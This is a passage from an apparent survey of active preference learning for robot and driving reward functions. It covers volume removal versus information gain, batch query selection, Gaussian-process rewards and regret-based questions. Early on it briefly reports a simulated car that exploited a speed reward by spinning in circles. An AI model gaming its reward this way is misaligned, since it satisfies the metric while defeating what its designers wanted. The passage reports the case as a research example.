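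People differ in how close two options must be before they call them equal, so Holladay and colleagues pair each possible cost function with several possible thresholds. The learner chooses questions only to distinguish between the cost functions, because the robot doesn't need to know the threshold.

In a user study, CLAUS seemed to need fewer questions than methods that forced a choice, and was nearly as accurate. Participants judged which of two lines was longer, which let Holladay and colleagues check the answers. But people may be unsure about robot motion for other reasons, such as liking one part of a trajectory and disliking another. In a newer method, from *Comparing Comparisons* (2025), people see two pairs of trajectories, choose the pair that is easier to tell apart, and give a preference only on that pair.

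### Simulated experts and small sets of questions

| Study | Hypothesis space | Source of questions | Who answered in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues | Weights on sensorimotor states | New behaviours, each compared with the best so far | A program |
| Wilson and colleagues | Policies with 12 to 100 parameters | Pairs of simulated clips | A program |
| Lepird | Weights on twelve measures | Designs already found by the search | A program, then aviation organizations |
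| Holladay and colleagues | Cost functions, each with a threshold for "about equal" | A set of possible comparisons | People, comparing lines |

None of these experiments tested whether choosing which questions to ask helps when a person compares a machine's movements. A program gave all the answers in the most impressive result, a reduction from more than 500 questions to 50.

Scoring every candidate question is also practical only for a small set. Lepird's method took about 10 seconds to choose among 100 pairs, and the time grew in proportion to the number of pairs. A set of 1,000 designs has about 500,000 pairs, so choosing a single question from all of them would take about 14 hours.

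The learners in the two studies from 2012 could create new behaviours, but only by sampling policies and running them. If an informative pair of clips required an unusual combination of movements, the learner could find that pair only by chance. In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues instead used optimization to construct the trajectories.

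## Continuous reward functions and driving trajectories, 2017

Sadigh and colleagues wanted to teach a car to drive the way a particular person would like. A hand-written reward function can fail. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated car that was rewarded for high speed on a highway and learned to spin in circles. Demonstrations can mislead too, because people want an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they do.

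Sadigh and colleagues asked people to compare trajectories instead. They built on *label ranking*, in which a learner uses preferences to predict the order of a fixed set of labels. They identified two differences in their own problem. Its questions were complex because each option was a continuous trajectory among other moving cars, and its hypothesis space was continuous because the weights in a reward function can take any value.

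They chose the questions actively because a learned reward function depends strongly on the scenes and trajectories the learner has seen. If every clip shows an empty road, no number of answers will reveal how much someone cares about the distance to other cars.

### Each answer cuts the space of weights

The reward of a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum of its features, added up over time:

$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi) = w \cdot \sum_{t} \phi(x^t, u^t)$$

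Here x^t is the state at step t, u^t is the action, φ gives the features at that step, and Φ gives their totals. Palan and colleagues used the same driving simulator with features for the car's distance from the centre of its lane, its speed, its heading and its distance to other vehicles.

To interpret an answer, the learner needs only the difference between the features of the two clips, ψ = Φ(A) − Φ(B). A person who never makes a mistake picks clip A if w · ψ is positive and clip B if it is negative. As in the polyhedral method, each answer cuts the space of weights in two, along the flat boundary where w · ψ is zero. Two pairs of clips with the same ψ are the same question to the learner, even if they look different to the person watching.

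Doubling all the weights doesn't change which clip has the higher reward, so the learner searches only weight vectors of length at most 1, and its main task is to find the vector's direction.

With two features, the possible directions form a circle. Suppose the features are speed and distance to the next car. A direction of 0° means the person cares only about going fast, and 90° means they care only about keeping their distance. The "hurried" driver from the earlier example, with weights of 3 and 1, is at 18°, and the "cautious" driver, with weights of 1 and 3, is at 72°. The learner starts with every direction on the circle as a possibility, because the person might enjoy driving slowly or close to other cars.

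Suppose the person being asked is cautious and never makes a mistake. The learner could ask these three questions:

| Question | Where it cuts the circle | Answer | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake closely (speed 0.9, distance 0.2) or hang back (0.5, 0.8)? | 34° and 214° | Hang back | 34° to 214° |
| Be 0.6 faster and 0.4 further away, or neither? | 124° and 304° | Faster and further away | 34° to 124° |
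| Be 0.5 faster but 0.1 closer, or neither? | 79° and 259° | Faster but closer | 34° to 79° |

Each answer halves the remaining arc of possible weights, so ten answers narrow the full circle to 360°/1,024, or about 0.35°. The midpoint search for a train surcharge also halved the range with each answer, so a continuous circle of weights is no harder to search than a line of prices.

### Allowing for mistakes

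A person who sometimes makes mistakes doesn't give the learner clean cuts. The learner starts from the Bradley-Terry model and simplifies it. If I is +1 when the person picks clip A and −1 when they pick clip B, the learner multiplies the probability of each set of weights by

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{\,I\, w \cdot \psi}\right)$$

Weights that give the chosen clip a higher reward than the other clip keep their full probability before rescaling. Weights that give it a lower reward lose probability, and they lose more when the difference is larger. The table compares this rule with the Bradley-Terry model for different values of I w · ψ, which is the chosen clip's reward minus the other clip's reward under weights w.

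| Margin in favour of the chosen clip | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Simplified | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two versions give nearly the same result for weights that conflict strongly with the answer. The simplified version treats all weights that agree with the answer equally, even if some gave that answer a much higher probability than others.

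The simplified function is *log-concave*, meaning its logarithm never curves upwards. The product of log-concave functions is also log-concave, so the posterior has a single peak however many answers the person gives. The Bradley-Terry model is log-concave too, so this property can't be the reason for the simplification. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) restate the 2017 method in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* and say that the simplification makes sampling faster.

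The posterior has no convenient formula, so the learner approximates it with samples. It draws them with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, which takes a random walk through the space of weights. At each step, the algorithm proposes a nearby point. It always moves there if the posterior is higher, and moves with a probability of one half if the posterior is half as high. The walk then visits each region in proportion to its probability. The algorithm also adapts the size and direction of its steps as it goes. Bıyık and Sadigh used 1,000 samples.

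This update handles mistakes caused by hesitation better than accidental button presses. If a person hesitates between two similar clips and picks the wrong one by a margin of 0.1, their true weights keep 90% of their probability before rescaling. If they press the wrong button when the margin is 3, their true weights keep only 5%, and it takes several good answers to make up for the loss. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) criticizes this line of work for having no protection against false answers, which it reports do a lot of harm.

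### Choosing questions by volume removal

The learner chooses questions by *volume removal*. In the earlier example, the hurried and cautious hypotheses were equally likely and gave the overtaking clip a 65% and a 20% chance of being picked, respectively. If the person picks that clip, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's probability of 0.5 by the chance it gave that answer. This leaves 0.32 for hurried and 0.10 for cautious, or 0.42 in total. Before Bayes' rule rescales these numbers to add up to 1, the learner counts the missing 0.58 as the volume that the answer removed. The other answer would remove 0.42.

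The learner doesn't know which answer it will get, so it scores a question by the smaller of the two volumes, and looks for the question with the highest score:

$$\max_{x^0,\; u_R,\; u_A,\; u_B}\; \min\left\{\, \mathbb{E}_w\left[1 - P(A \mid w)\right],\; \mathbb{E}_w\left[1 - P(B \mid w)\right] \,\right\}$$

P(A | w) is the probability that a person with weights w picks clip A, and the averages are over the sampled weights. Under "max", x⁰ is the starting state, u_R lists the actions of the other cars, and u_A and u_B list the actions of the person's own car in clips A and B.

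Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two volumes add up to 1, so the score can't exceed 0.5. It reaches 0.5 when the learner considers both answers equally likely. If people never made mistakes, such a question would cut the remaining weights in half, as on the circle. Researchers later found that an even split doesn't guarantee an informative question. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* describes a version that averages the volume over the possible answers instead of taking the smaller volume. Both versions choose the same question for pairs of clips, but the average also works when the person chooses among three or more.

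Planning the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so the learner only looks one question ahead. Sadigh and colleagues proved a limit on how much this can cost. Suppose the best possible plan removes a certain volume in k questions. Volume removal has diminishing returns, since an answer removes less if other answers have already removed part of the same volume. It follows that some question always removes, on average, at least 1/k of the volume still missing compared with the best plan. The learner asks the question that removes the most, so after n questions the missing share is at most

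$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^n \le e^{-n/k}$$

This equals ε when n = k ln(1/ε). For example, if the best plan takes 20 questions, the learner removes at least 95% as much volume as that plan within 60 questions.

Bıyık and Sadigh extend the bound to their own method and list its assumptions: people answer as the model predicts, the simplified update does not make the estimate worse, the sampled weights represent the posterior accurately, and the optimizer always finds the best question. The last assumption is strong because the optimizer can get stuck in a local optimum.

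The bound also guarantees little about how well the car will drive. It compares the learner with the best plan that uses the same set of questions, so it holds even if none of those questions is useful. It also measures volume rather than accuracy. On the circle, removing 95% of the volume leaves 18°. With more features, the remaining 5% can be a long sliver that leaves one trade-off almost completely undetermined, like the strip of part-worths 40 long and 5 high in the railway example.

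### Constructing two drives and a scene

The learner constructs its trajectories using a model of how the cars move:

$$x^{t+1} = f(x^t, u_H^t, u_R^t)$$

This says that the next state depends on the current state, the actions of the person's car (u_H) and the actions of the other cars (u_R). To construct a question, the learner repeats four steps:

1. It takes a starting state, a list of actions for the other cars, and two lists of actions for the person's car.
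2. It runs the model forward twice to get two trajectories, and computes the features of each.
3. It uses the sampled weights to work out how much volume each answer would remove.
4. It changes the starting state and the actions slightly in whatever direction increases the score, using a quasi-Newton method, which estimates the slope and curvature of the score.

The search stops when no small change helps. Both trajectories start from the same state so that people can compare them.

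The model produces every trajectory from the car's controls, so the car could perform any drive the learner generates. But the learner has to search a large space. If a clip lasts five seconds and the car receives a steering command and an acceleration command ten times a second, two clips have 200 adjustable numbers, not counting the scene. A consumer survey with eight attributes needs only sixteen entries to describe two products.

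To get more realistic trajectories in their own experiments, Bıyık and Sadigh stopped the optimizer from controlling the other cars.

The method also needs a model that predicts the other cars, which is available in a simulator but not on a real road. Its absence is a bigger problem for driving afterwards than for asking questions, since the person answering only watches a simulation.

### When the car can't make the best cut

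On the circle, the learner could halve the remaining arc with each question because it could choose any combination of speed and distance. If the car's dynamics only allowed pairs of clips that cut the circle at multiples of 30°, the cuts would divide it into twelve arcs. After three or four answers, the learner would know which arc contains the person's weights, but it could not narrow that arc further because the earlier answers would already determine the answer to every remaining question.

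If the learner guesses the middle of the arc, it is at most 15° off. This error is harmless in the scene where it asked the questions, because all the weights in the arc rank the possible trajectories there in the same order. If they ranked any pair differently, a question about that pair would have cut the arc further. The error matters only in a scene that allows different trajectories.

Palan and colleagues saw a failure of this kind with a robot arm that learned from demonstrations to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. For several people, the learned reward function gave too much weight to avoiding collisions. In one test scene, where the obstacle was closer to the robot than in training, the arm didn't try to reach the goal.

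The learner can avoid some of these problems by changing the scene. For example, moving another car into the next lane may create a trade-off between speed and distance that doesn't exist on an empty road. The 2017 method could already change where the cars started and how the other cars moved. *CRED* (2026) still treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, but it searches for informative environments as well as informative pairs of trajectories.

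A real car's steering and acceleration are continuous, so the learner is rarely limited to cuts every 30° and can often find two trajectories that differ slightly in the direction it needs. But if the car's dynamics keep that difference small, the question is hard to answer. If ψ has length 0.1, w · ψ is at most 0.1, because w has length at most 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, even a person whose weights point exactly along ψ would then pick the better trajectory only 52.5% of the time. Each answer would provide at most 0.0018 bits, so the learner would need more than 500 answers to gain one bit.

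### What the tests found

Sadigh and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator. They measured *alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the true ones, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0.97 for an error of 15°. Their method approached the desired reward function faster than methods that didn't choose questions actively and methods that didn't synthesize them. Earlier experiments had rarely tested synthesis separately from active choice.

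They also ran a study with real people. Bıyık and Sadigh say its results fit their own finding that people's driving preferences were very similar. This is reassuring about the method, since most people presumably want to stay in their lane and avoid crashes. But it also means that driving was a weak test of whether the method can learn how people's preferences differ. If most people want nearly the same thing, a learner could ask many fewer questions by starting from earlier people's answers, as market researchers did when they pooled data across respondents.

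Bıyık and Sadigh used a faster variant of the method, with four features, and asked ten participants 150 questions each about driving. They report that 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving in a test where the speed was fixed and the system controlled only the steering. Two participants differed from the rest. One preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. The study didn't test randomly chosen questions on real people, so it doesn't show how many fewer answers were needed when the questions were chosen actively.

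Later researchers used the 2017 method as a baseline. Palan and colleagues tested whether starting with a demonstration would improve it. They had a program answer the questions. The table shows how many comparisons the original method needed to reach the same alignment as one demonstration and ten comparisons.

| Task | Comparisons needed without a demonstration |
|---|---|
| Drive on a highway | 30 |
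| Land a spacecraft | 35 |
| Reach a goal with a robot arm | 20 |

One demonstration was therefore worth between 10 and 25 comparisons, similar to the 15 or so that replaced a demonstration in the APRIL experiments. Palan and colleagues say that learning from comparisons usually takes a long time to reach the right region of weights, then converges quickly. But on the robot arm task, where good demonstrations are hard to give, starting with three demonstrations led to worse results than starting with one.

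### Where the time went

In a study by Palan and colleagues, 15 people trained a physical robot arm with a demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants had to wait about 45 seconds for the learner to generate each comparison, and several complained.

In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) attribute the slowness of learning to both difficulties from 2017. The learner has to sample from a continuous space of reward functions, and the continuous states and actions in the trajectories often slow it further. Timings from the 2018 study by Bıyık and Sadigh help separate the two effects. They compared the original method with a batch method that chooses ten questions at once from 500,000 pairs of trajectories prepared in advance. The original method samples the weights for every question, while the batch method samples them once for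 every ten.

| Task | Constructing one question | Choosing ten prepared questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79 s | 54 s | 25 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 177 s | 41 s | 136 s |
| Driving an underpowered car up a hill | 96 s | 38 s | 58 s |
| Swimming | 189 s | 38 s | 151 s |
| Throwing a ball | 149 s | 41 s | 108 s |

If one round of sampling takes about as long in both methods, it can't take longer than the total in the middle column. The original method must then spend at least the difference on constructing the trajectories. That is more than half its time on every task except driving, where it is about a third. These are minimum figures, because the middle column also includes the time spent scoring the prepared pairs. (It leaves out the time needed to prepare them, so the table exaggerates how much time a prepared set saves overall.)

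Constructing trajectories also made the questions worse on some tasks. The score has many local peaks, so the optimizer may stop at a poor one. Palan and colleagues warn that when a robot has many controls, the two resulting trajectories may reveal little about what the person wants.

One of Bıyık and Sadigh's tests comes close to isolating this problem. They set up an artificial system in which the controls were the features, so the learner could set each feature directly, like a market researcher describing an imaginary product. On this task, the original method needed fewer questions than any alternative, even though the simulated person made mistakes. It did poorly on the spacecraft and ball-throwing tasks, where the controls affect the features through physics, even though the answers were error-free. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that the optimizer got stuck. The tasks differed in other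 ways, including their features, so this isn't a controlled experiment. But a continuous hypothesis space can't explain the difference in performance, because the weights were continuous in every task.

### How new was the difficulty?

Researchers had used continuous hypothesis spaces before 2017. Part-worths in consumer surveys can also take any value, and the polyhedral method had been cutting up that space since the early 2000s. Akrour and colleagues had also learned continuous weights from comparisons, as had Lepird.

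Nor does a continuous space require an unreasonable number of answers. With n two-way answers, a learner can reach at most 2ⁿ different conclusions. To guarantee an error of at most 5°, it needs enough conclusions to have one within 5° of every possible direction. This sets a minimum number of answers, even if the person never makes a mistake and the learner can ask anything:

| Weights to learn | Where this number came up | Minimum number of answers |
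|---|---|---|
| 2 | The circle example | 6 |
| 4 | Bıyık and Sadigh's driving study | 13 |
| 7 | *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* | 24 |
| 18 | The survey about executive education | 64 |

Halving the permitted error adds only about one answer for each weight after the first. The number of weights matters much more, and by that measure the business school had a harder problem than the roboticists. (It managed with a short survey because it could pool people's answers and didn't need to know each person's priorities so precisely.)

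Palan and colleagues call learning from comparisons very inefficient because it tries to learn a continuous, high-dimensional function from two-way answers. Two-way answers do provide little information, but learning four weights doesn't require much, as the minimums above show. The gap between 13 answers and the 70 in the driving study must have other causes, such as human error, imperfect questions and perhaps a stricter standard for good driving.

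The claim about complex queries is better supported. Wilson and colleagues had only sampled policies to get their clips, and market researchers had constructed products for their queries without having to account for laws of motion. Sadigh and colleagues optimized trajectories directly, in scenes with other moving cars.

People also have to watch and remember the trajectories, in which speed, position and distance all change at once. One participant in the robot arm study said it was hard to tell what the questions were asking, and suggested that the system point out differences such as which trajectory avoids a collision better.

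*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) points out that the usual answer model assumes people respond only to the total reward, and doesn't explicitly represent what they pay attention to. Suppose one clip shows a near miss and the other shows the car drifting out of its lane. A viewer who notices only the near miss picks the second clip, and the learner infers that the viewer cares less about staying in lane than about keeping a safe distance. If people regularly overlook the drift, more answers will make the learner more confident in this mistaken inference.

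The reward functions in these experiments were also simpler than the phrase "continuous hypothesis space" suggests. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* notes that the methods only work for weighted sums of features chosen in advance. The driving experiments with four features therefore had four numbers to learn. If a passenger hates sudden braking and no feature measures it, the learner can't represent that preference. It will instead attribute the passenger's answers to preferences about speed or distance, and may produce a car that drives slowly but still brakes hard.

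## Which question is best, and best for what, from 2018

Volume removal, the method used to choose the driving questions in 2017, gives its top score to any question whose two answers are equally likely under the learner's model. A question that shows a person the same clip twice therefore gets the top score, even though the person can only guess and the answer gives the learner no information.

### Two identical clips

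Bıyık and colleagues proved in 2019 that a useless question, one that offers K copies of the same trajectory, is a global maximum of the volume removal score. An answer to a question with K trajectories removes on average at most 1 − 1/K of the volume, and identical trajectories reach that limit, which is 0.5 for two trajectories.

The table compares four questions using the earlier example, in which the driver is equally likely to be hurried (weights of 3 on speed and 1 on distance) or cautious (1 on speed and 3 on distance).

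| Question | Hurried driver picks the first | Cautious driver picks the first | Volume score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same clip twice | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Be 0.1 faster and 0.1 closer, or neither | 55% | 45% | 0.50 | 0.007 bits |
| Overtake closely, or hang back | 65% | 20% | 0.42 | 0.15 bits |
| Be as fast and close as possible, or as slow and distant as possible | 88% | 12% | 0.50 | 0.47 bits |

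Volume removal ranks the identical clips above the informative overtaking question. It also rates the second question as highly as the last one, although the last provides about 66 times as much information.

This happens because volume removal depends only on how unsure the learner is about the answer, while information gain also subtracts the person's own uncertainty. For two identical clips, both uncertainties are 1 bit, so the gain is zero, the lowest possible value. The two scores take about the same time to compute.

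Clips that differ only slightly cause the same problem. Bıyık and colleagues describe a robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. Volume removal halves the range by asking the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. The answer would provide a full bit of information if people could tell those speeds apart.

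The 2017 method had worked in tests despite this flaw. Bıyık and colleagues' explanation is that the optimizer often stopped at a local maximum, where the question could be more informative than the best-scoring one. On that account, a better optimizer would have made the method worse. (The proof also assumes that the probabilities of the answers add up to 1, as they do in the Bradley-Terry model. The simplified rule that the 2017 method used for updating its weights gives both answers a factor of 1 when the clips are identical, so a score based on that rule would rate the pair at zero.)

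### Testing the easier questions

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria on four simulated tasks, including driving and tossing an object into a basket. For each task they drew 100 sets of true weights at random and had a program answer the questions. Learning the weights was faster with information gain on all four tasks. The program also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, especially early on, and slightly fewer than with random questions.

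Letting the simulated person answer "about equal" helped volume removal, because a pair of identical clips no longer gets the highest score. Information gain still did better than volume removal with that option.

The comparison may have put volume removal at a disadvantage. To save time, the learner scored 500,000 prepared pairs of clips and asked about the highest-scoring pair, instead of searching with an optimizer. Scoring the whole pool is more likely than using an optimizer to find the nearly identical clips that volume removal overrates.

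In the user study, 15 people answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 answered questions about a physical robot arm. Each person got 15 questions from each method in a shuffled order, without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated the information gain questions as significantly easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also said significantly less often that they couldn't tell the options apart.

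At the end, participants compared two trajectories, one optimized for each learned reward function. They significantly preferred the one from information gain in both driving and tossing. Bıyık and colleagues left the robot arm out of this comparison because optimizing its trajectory would have taken too long. The study shows that information gain beats volume removal with real people, but it had no random baseline, so it doesn't show that either beats choosing questions at random.

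Bıyık and colleagues also proposed a rule for when to stop. Each question has a penalty in bits, and the learner stops when no remaining question provides more information than its penalty. If every penalty were 0.1 bits, the last two questions in the table would be worth asking, but not the first two. It is hard to decide how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth. Decision aids that measure the value of an answer in euros avoid this problem because the purpose of the answer is known.

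It is less clear how close information gain comes to the best possible sequence of questions. The 2019 paper claims a guarantee like the one for volume removal, but *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) says that no guarantee is known. Bıyık co-wrote both papers. Guarantees of this kind rely on diminishing returns, but a surprising answer can make the next question more valuable. For example, if an unexpected answer lowers the learner's probability for one hypothesis from 90% to 50%, the learner has more left to find out than before.

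### Ten questions at a time

Choosing questions by information gain did not shorten the wait between them. Bıyık and Sadigh addressed that wait in 2018 by choosing ten questions at a time from a prepared set. The learner simulates random actions to make a set of trajectories, scores every pair, and keeps the 200 best pairs. It then picks ten of those to ask about, and updates its posterior only after the person has answered all ten.

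The drawback is that the second question in a batch can't take account of the answer to the first. If the learner simply takes the ten questions with the highest scores, many of them will be nearly the same question. Checking every possible group of ten isn't an option, because 200 questions form about 2 × 10¹⁶ such groups. Bıyık and Sadigh tried several shortcuts:

- *Medoid selection* sorts the 200 questions into ten clusters of similar ones and asks the most central question in each. One version uses only the questions on the outer boundary of the set, which are further apart.
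- *Successive elimination* finds the two most similar questions, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten are left.

Biyik and colleagues (2024) added a method based on *determinantal point processes*, which are probability distributions that favour varied sets. In its simplest form, the method gives two questions with information gains a and b and a similarity of s the joint score

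$$(ab)^2\,(1 - s^2)$$

Two near-duplicate questions worth 0.5 bits each, with a similarity of 0.95, have a joint score of 0.006. Replacing the second with a question worth 0.4 bits, with a similarity of 0.3 to the first, raises the score to 0.036. The learner therefore accepts a somewhat less informative question to avoid asking nearly the same thing twice. It builds the batch by repeatedly adding whichever question raises the joint score most.

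This method learned significantly faster than the other batch methods on four of five simulated tasks, all tested with error-free answers. Successive elimination did best on the fifth task, which was landing a spacecraft. Picking the ten highest scores did worst overall.

Choosing questions in batches yields less information per question than choosing them one at a time. Bıyık and Sadigh could guarantee that a batch method matches one-at-a-time selection only if it asks ten times as many questions, because their proof assumes that nine questions in each batch are worthless. The actual loss was much smaller. On their artificial task, where the learner could set each feature directly, batch methods needed more questions than one-at-a-time selection but fewer than random choice.

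In the 2024 timings, the batch methods took about 3 seconds per question, while constructing a question took 36 seconds for driving and 146 seconds for a swimming robot. In four minutes of computing, a learner could construct about 6 driving questions or choose about 80 in batches. The gap narrows to about 5 questions versus 18 if the four minutes also include 10 seconds for the person to answer each one.

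Biyik and colleagues acknowledge that the methods weren't compared under the same conditions, because only the batch methods used prepared pairs. Part of the saving therefore comes from not having to construct trajectories.

Random actions rarely produce good driving, but a learner can still work out the weights from comparisons of bad trajectories, as long as the differences between them cover all the features. Batches also let several people answer at once, which is useful if they want roughly the same thing.

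### Twenty chosen questions against 280

*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, May 2026) compared choosing queries from a pool with synthesizing them on a control problem. *Model predictive control* (MPC) plans a short way ahead at every step and chooses the actions that minimize an objective function. GLISp tuned such controllers by comparing settings, whereas the learner in this paper inferred the objective function itself from preferences between pairs of trajectories. It used the Bradley-Terry model with the sign reversed so that lower values are better.

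The system was three masses joined by springs, which the controller had to bring to rest by pushing the outer two. Both methods started with 20 answered pairs and added 20 more:

- The pool-based learner chose from 280 prepared pairs. It multiplied its uncertainty about the answer by a measure of variety, which combined the distance from earlier pairs with the distance between the two trajectories in the pair. The second distance was necessary because nearly identical trajectories always look uncertain, the same flaw as in volume removal.
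- The synthesizing learner picked a starting position far from the earlier ones. From there it ran its latest controller against a randomly chosen older one and asked which did better. This is closer to APRIL, where new behaviour competes with old, than to searching for the most informative pair.

The table shows how many time steps the resulting controllers took to bring the masses to rest from 200 starting positions.

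| Questions used for training | Answers | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 20 and the whole pool | 300 | 8.86 | 17 |
| The first 20 and 20 chosen from the pool | 40 | 8.48 | 13 |
| The first 20 and 20 synthesized | 40 | 9.55 | 19 |

Both controllers did about as well as the one trained on 300 answers and better than one trained on 20 random pairs from the pool. The synthesized questions led to slower settling but gentler pushes, and gentler pushes mattered when two trajectories took equally long.

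All the answers came from a fixed rule that favored shorter settling times and, in a tie, smaller forces. The researchers also trained two versions of the controller in every round and kept the one that settled faster in a separate test. They point out that with a real user this would take another comparison each round, so the true total is at least 60 answers instead of 40, still far fewer than 300.

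### Rewards that are not weighted sums

The methods described so far in this section for choosing questions about robots all learned a fixed set of weights or parameters, and most assumed a weighted sum of features. A weighted sum can capture a passenger's preference for a moderate speed only if the designer has supplied a feature such as "difference from 50 kilometres per hour".

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) instead used a Gaussian process, as hearing-aid researchers had done for sound settings. The method assumes only that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. Comparisons can't determine a zero point for the reward, so the method sets the reward of one arbitrary trajectory to zero.

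Information gain is harder to compute for this model. With a weighted sum, the learner can draw 1,000 sets of weights once and use them to score every pair, but with a Gaussian process it would have to sample the function again for each pair. The researchers therefore derived an approximate formula that needs only the predicted difference between the two rewards and the uncertainty about that difference. A pair scores well if the predicted rewards are close but the difference is very uncertain. Two identical trajectories score zero because the difference between their rewards is certain.

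They tested the method with ten people who taught a robot arm a version of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person privately gave the targets different scores. The robot controlled only the speed and angle of its shot and didn't know where the targets were. A weighted sum of speed and angle is always highest at a corner of the range, so it can't represent the preferences of someone whose favorite target is in the middle. Each person answered 15 questions for each of three methods and five random questions for testing.

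| Reward model and questions | Test answers predicted correctly | Average rating of the final shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

Unlike earlier experiments, this one compared active choice with a random baseline using real people to judge a robot's movements. Active choice did significantly better on both measures, although the test was small. Ten people each answered five test questions, so the difference in accuracy is 37 correct predictions out of 50 against 31. The ratings also suggest that the choice of reward model can matter more than the choice of questions, since random questions with a Gaussian process led to better shots on average than well-chosen questions with a weighted sum.

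In simulations, the Gaussian process did better than a weighted sum when the true reward was a quadratic function. When the true reward was a weighted sum, the simpler model learned faster, but the Gaussian process reached similar accuracy.

The advantage of active choice in these simulations depended on which trajectories the researchers used for testing. Most trajectories made from random actions are dull, with the car creeping back and forth or the robot missing the object it is supposed to hit. The researchers therefore selected a varied test set. They warn that a very large test set would be full of dull trajectories, and that random questions could then look as good as chosen ones or better, because random questions also cover mostly dull trajectories and so prepare the learner for that test.

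This flexibility has drawbacks. The computation gets heavy when there are many features, so the researchers assume only a few. Each comparison usually adds two trajectories to the model, so after 200 comparisons it works with a 400-by-400 table. A Gaussian process of this kind also provides little information about trajectories unlike any the person has compared, because its estimate for them returns to its starting value. A weighted sum can still make a prediction there, such as that a car going twice as fast will be twice as good, though this may be wrong. A designer still has to choose the features, since using every position and action in the trajectory would make the space far too large.

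### Different rewards, same behaviour

A Gaussian process has no weights to compare with the true ones, so the mini-golf study measured how well the model predicted people's answers. Even when the reward function is a weighted sum, weight accuracy is a questionable measure of success, because different reward functions can produce the same behaviour.

The simplest case is scale. Doubling every reward changes only how consistently a person answers, not how the car drives, so a learner designed to remove all its uncertainty may use some of its questions to measure that consistency.

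A less obvious case is *potential shaping*. It adds to the reward for each step the change in some quantity h that depends only on the state:

$$r'(s, s') = r(s, s') + h(s') - h(s)$$

Here s is the state before the step and s′ is the state after it. Adding up the steps cancels the intermediate values of h and leaves the final value minus the starting value. (If later rewards count for less, h(s′) has to be multiplied by the same discount.) For example, if a car gets an extra point for every kilometre it gets closer to its destination, every completed trip from 5 kilometres away earns 5 extra points, whatever the route or speed, so the extra points don't change which trip is best.

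Short clips can make this bonus look important. If one clip ends 100 metres closer to the destination than another, it earns an extra 0.1 points. The learner could use questions to learn whether the person values progress for its own sake, even though the answer doesn't affect the choice between completed trips.

Ng, Harada and Russell described potential shaping in 1999. Skalse and colleagues (2023) later studied systematically which changes to a reward function a learner can't detect from different kinds of data, and which of those changes affect what a machine does with the reward function. The learner doesn't need to detect changes that leave the machine's behaviour the same.

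The choices available to the machine make further differences irrelevant. Suppose a car can drive a certain road in three ways:

| Drive | Speed | Distance to other cars |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Slow | 0 | 1 |

On the circle of weights, 0° means caring only about speed and 90° means caring only about distance. The moderate drive is best for everyone between 18° and 63°, so a learner that has narrowed a person's weights to between 20° and 60° can already choose that drive. A question that splits this range at 40° could provide almost a full bit of information without changing the choice.

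### Asking only what affects the behaviour

Several researchers have designed criteria that ignore such differences. The table gives the rewards of three possible passengers, whom the learner considers equally likely.

| Drive | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Steady | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Slow | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Anna and Ben both like the fast drive best and disagree only about the other two. Carla likes the slow drive best. If passengers never make mistakes, the learner can compare two possible questions like this:

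| Question | Information about who the passenger is | Information about whether fast beats slow | Chance afterwards that two plausible passengers share a favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady or slow? | 0.92 bits | 0.25 bits | 67% |
| Fast or slow? | 0.92 bits | 0.92 bits | 100% |

The questions score equally on ordinary information gain, shown in the first column, but only the second question always reveals which drive to choose. A passenger who prefers slow to steady could be Ben or Carla, who want opposite things.

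*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) proposed choosing questions by regret. For a pair of possible reward functions, the learner works out the best trajectory under each, and how much would be lost by using that trajectory if the other reward function were true. It adds the two losses and multiplies the sum by the probability of each reward function. The person is then asked to choose between the two best trajectories from the pair with the highest result.

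In the example, Anna and Carla would each lose 6 points if they got the other's favourite, for a total loss of 12. Anna and Ben share a favourite, so their total loss is zero. The learner therefore asks about fast and slow. Market researchers had also used regret to choose questions, but minimax regret ignored how likely each possibility was.

In simulations, choosing questions by regret converged faster than choosing them by entropy, and the questions were easier to answer. This makes sense because each trajectory in a question is the best one for some possible user, so the two are likely to differ in ways that matter. Wilde and colleagues also measured error by how much worse the learned behaviour was than the best behaviour, instead of by the similarity of the weights. This measure better predicted how the learned preferences would perform in other situations. They had not yet tested the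 method with real users.

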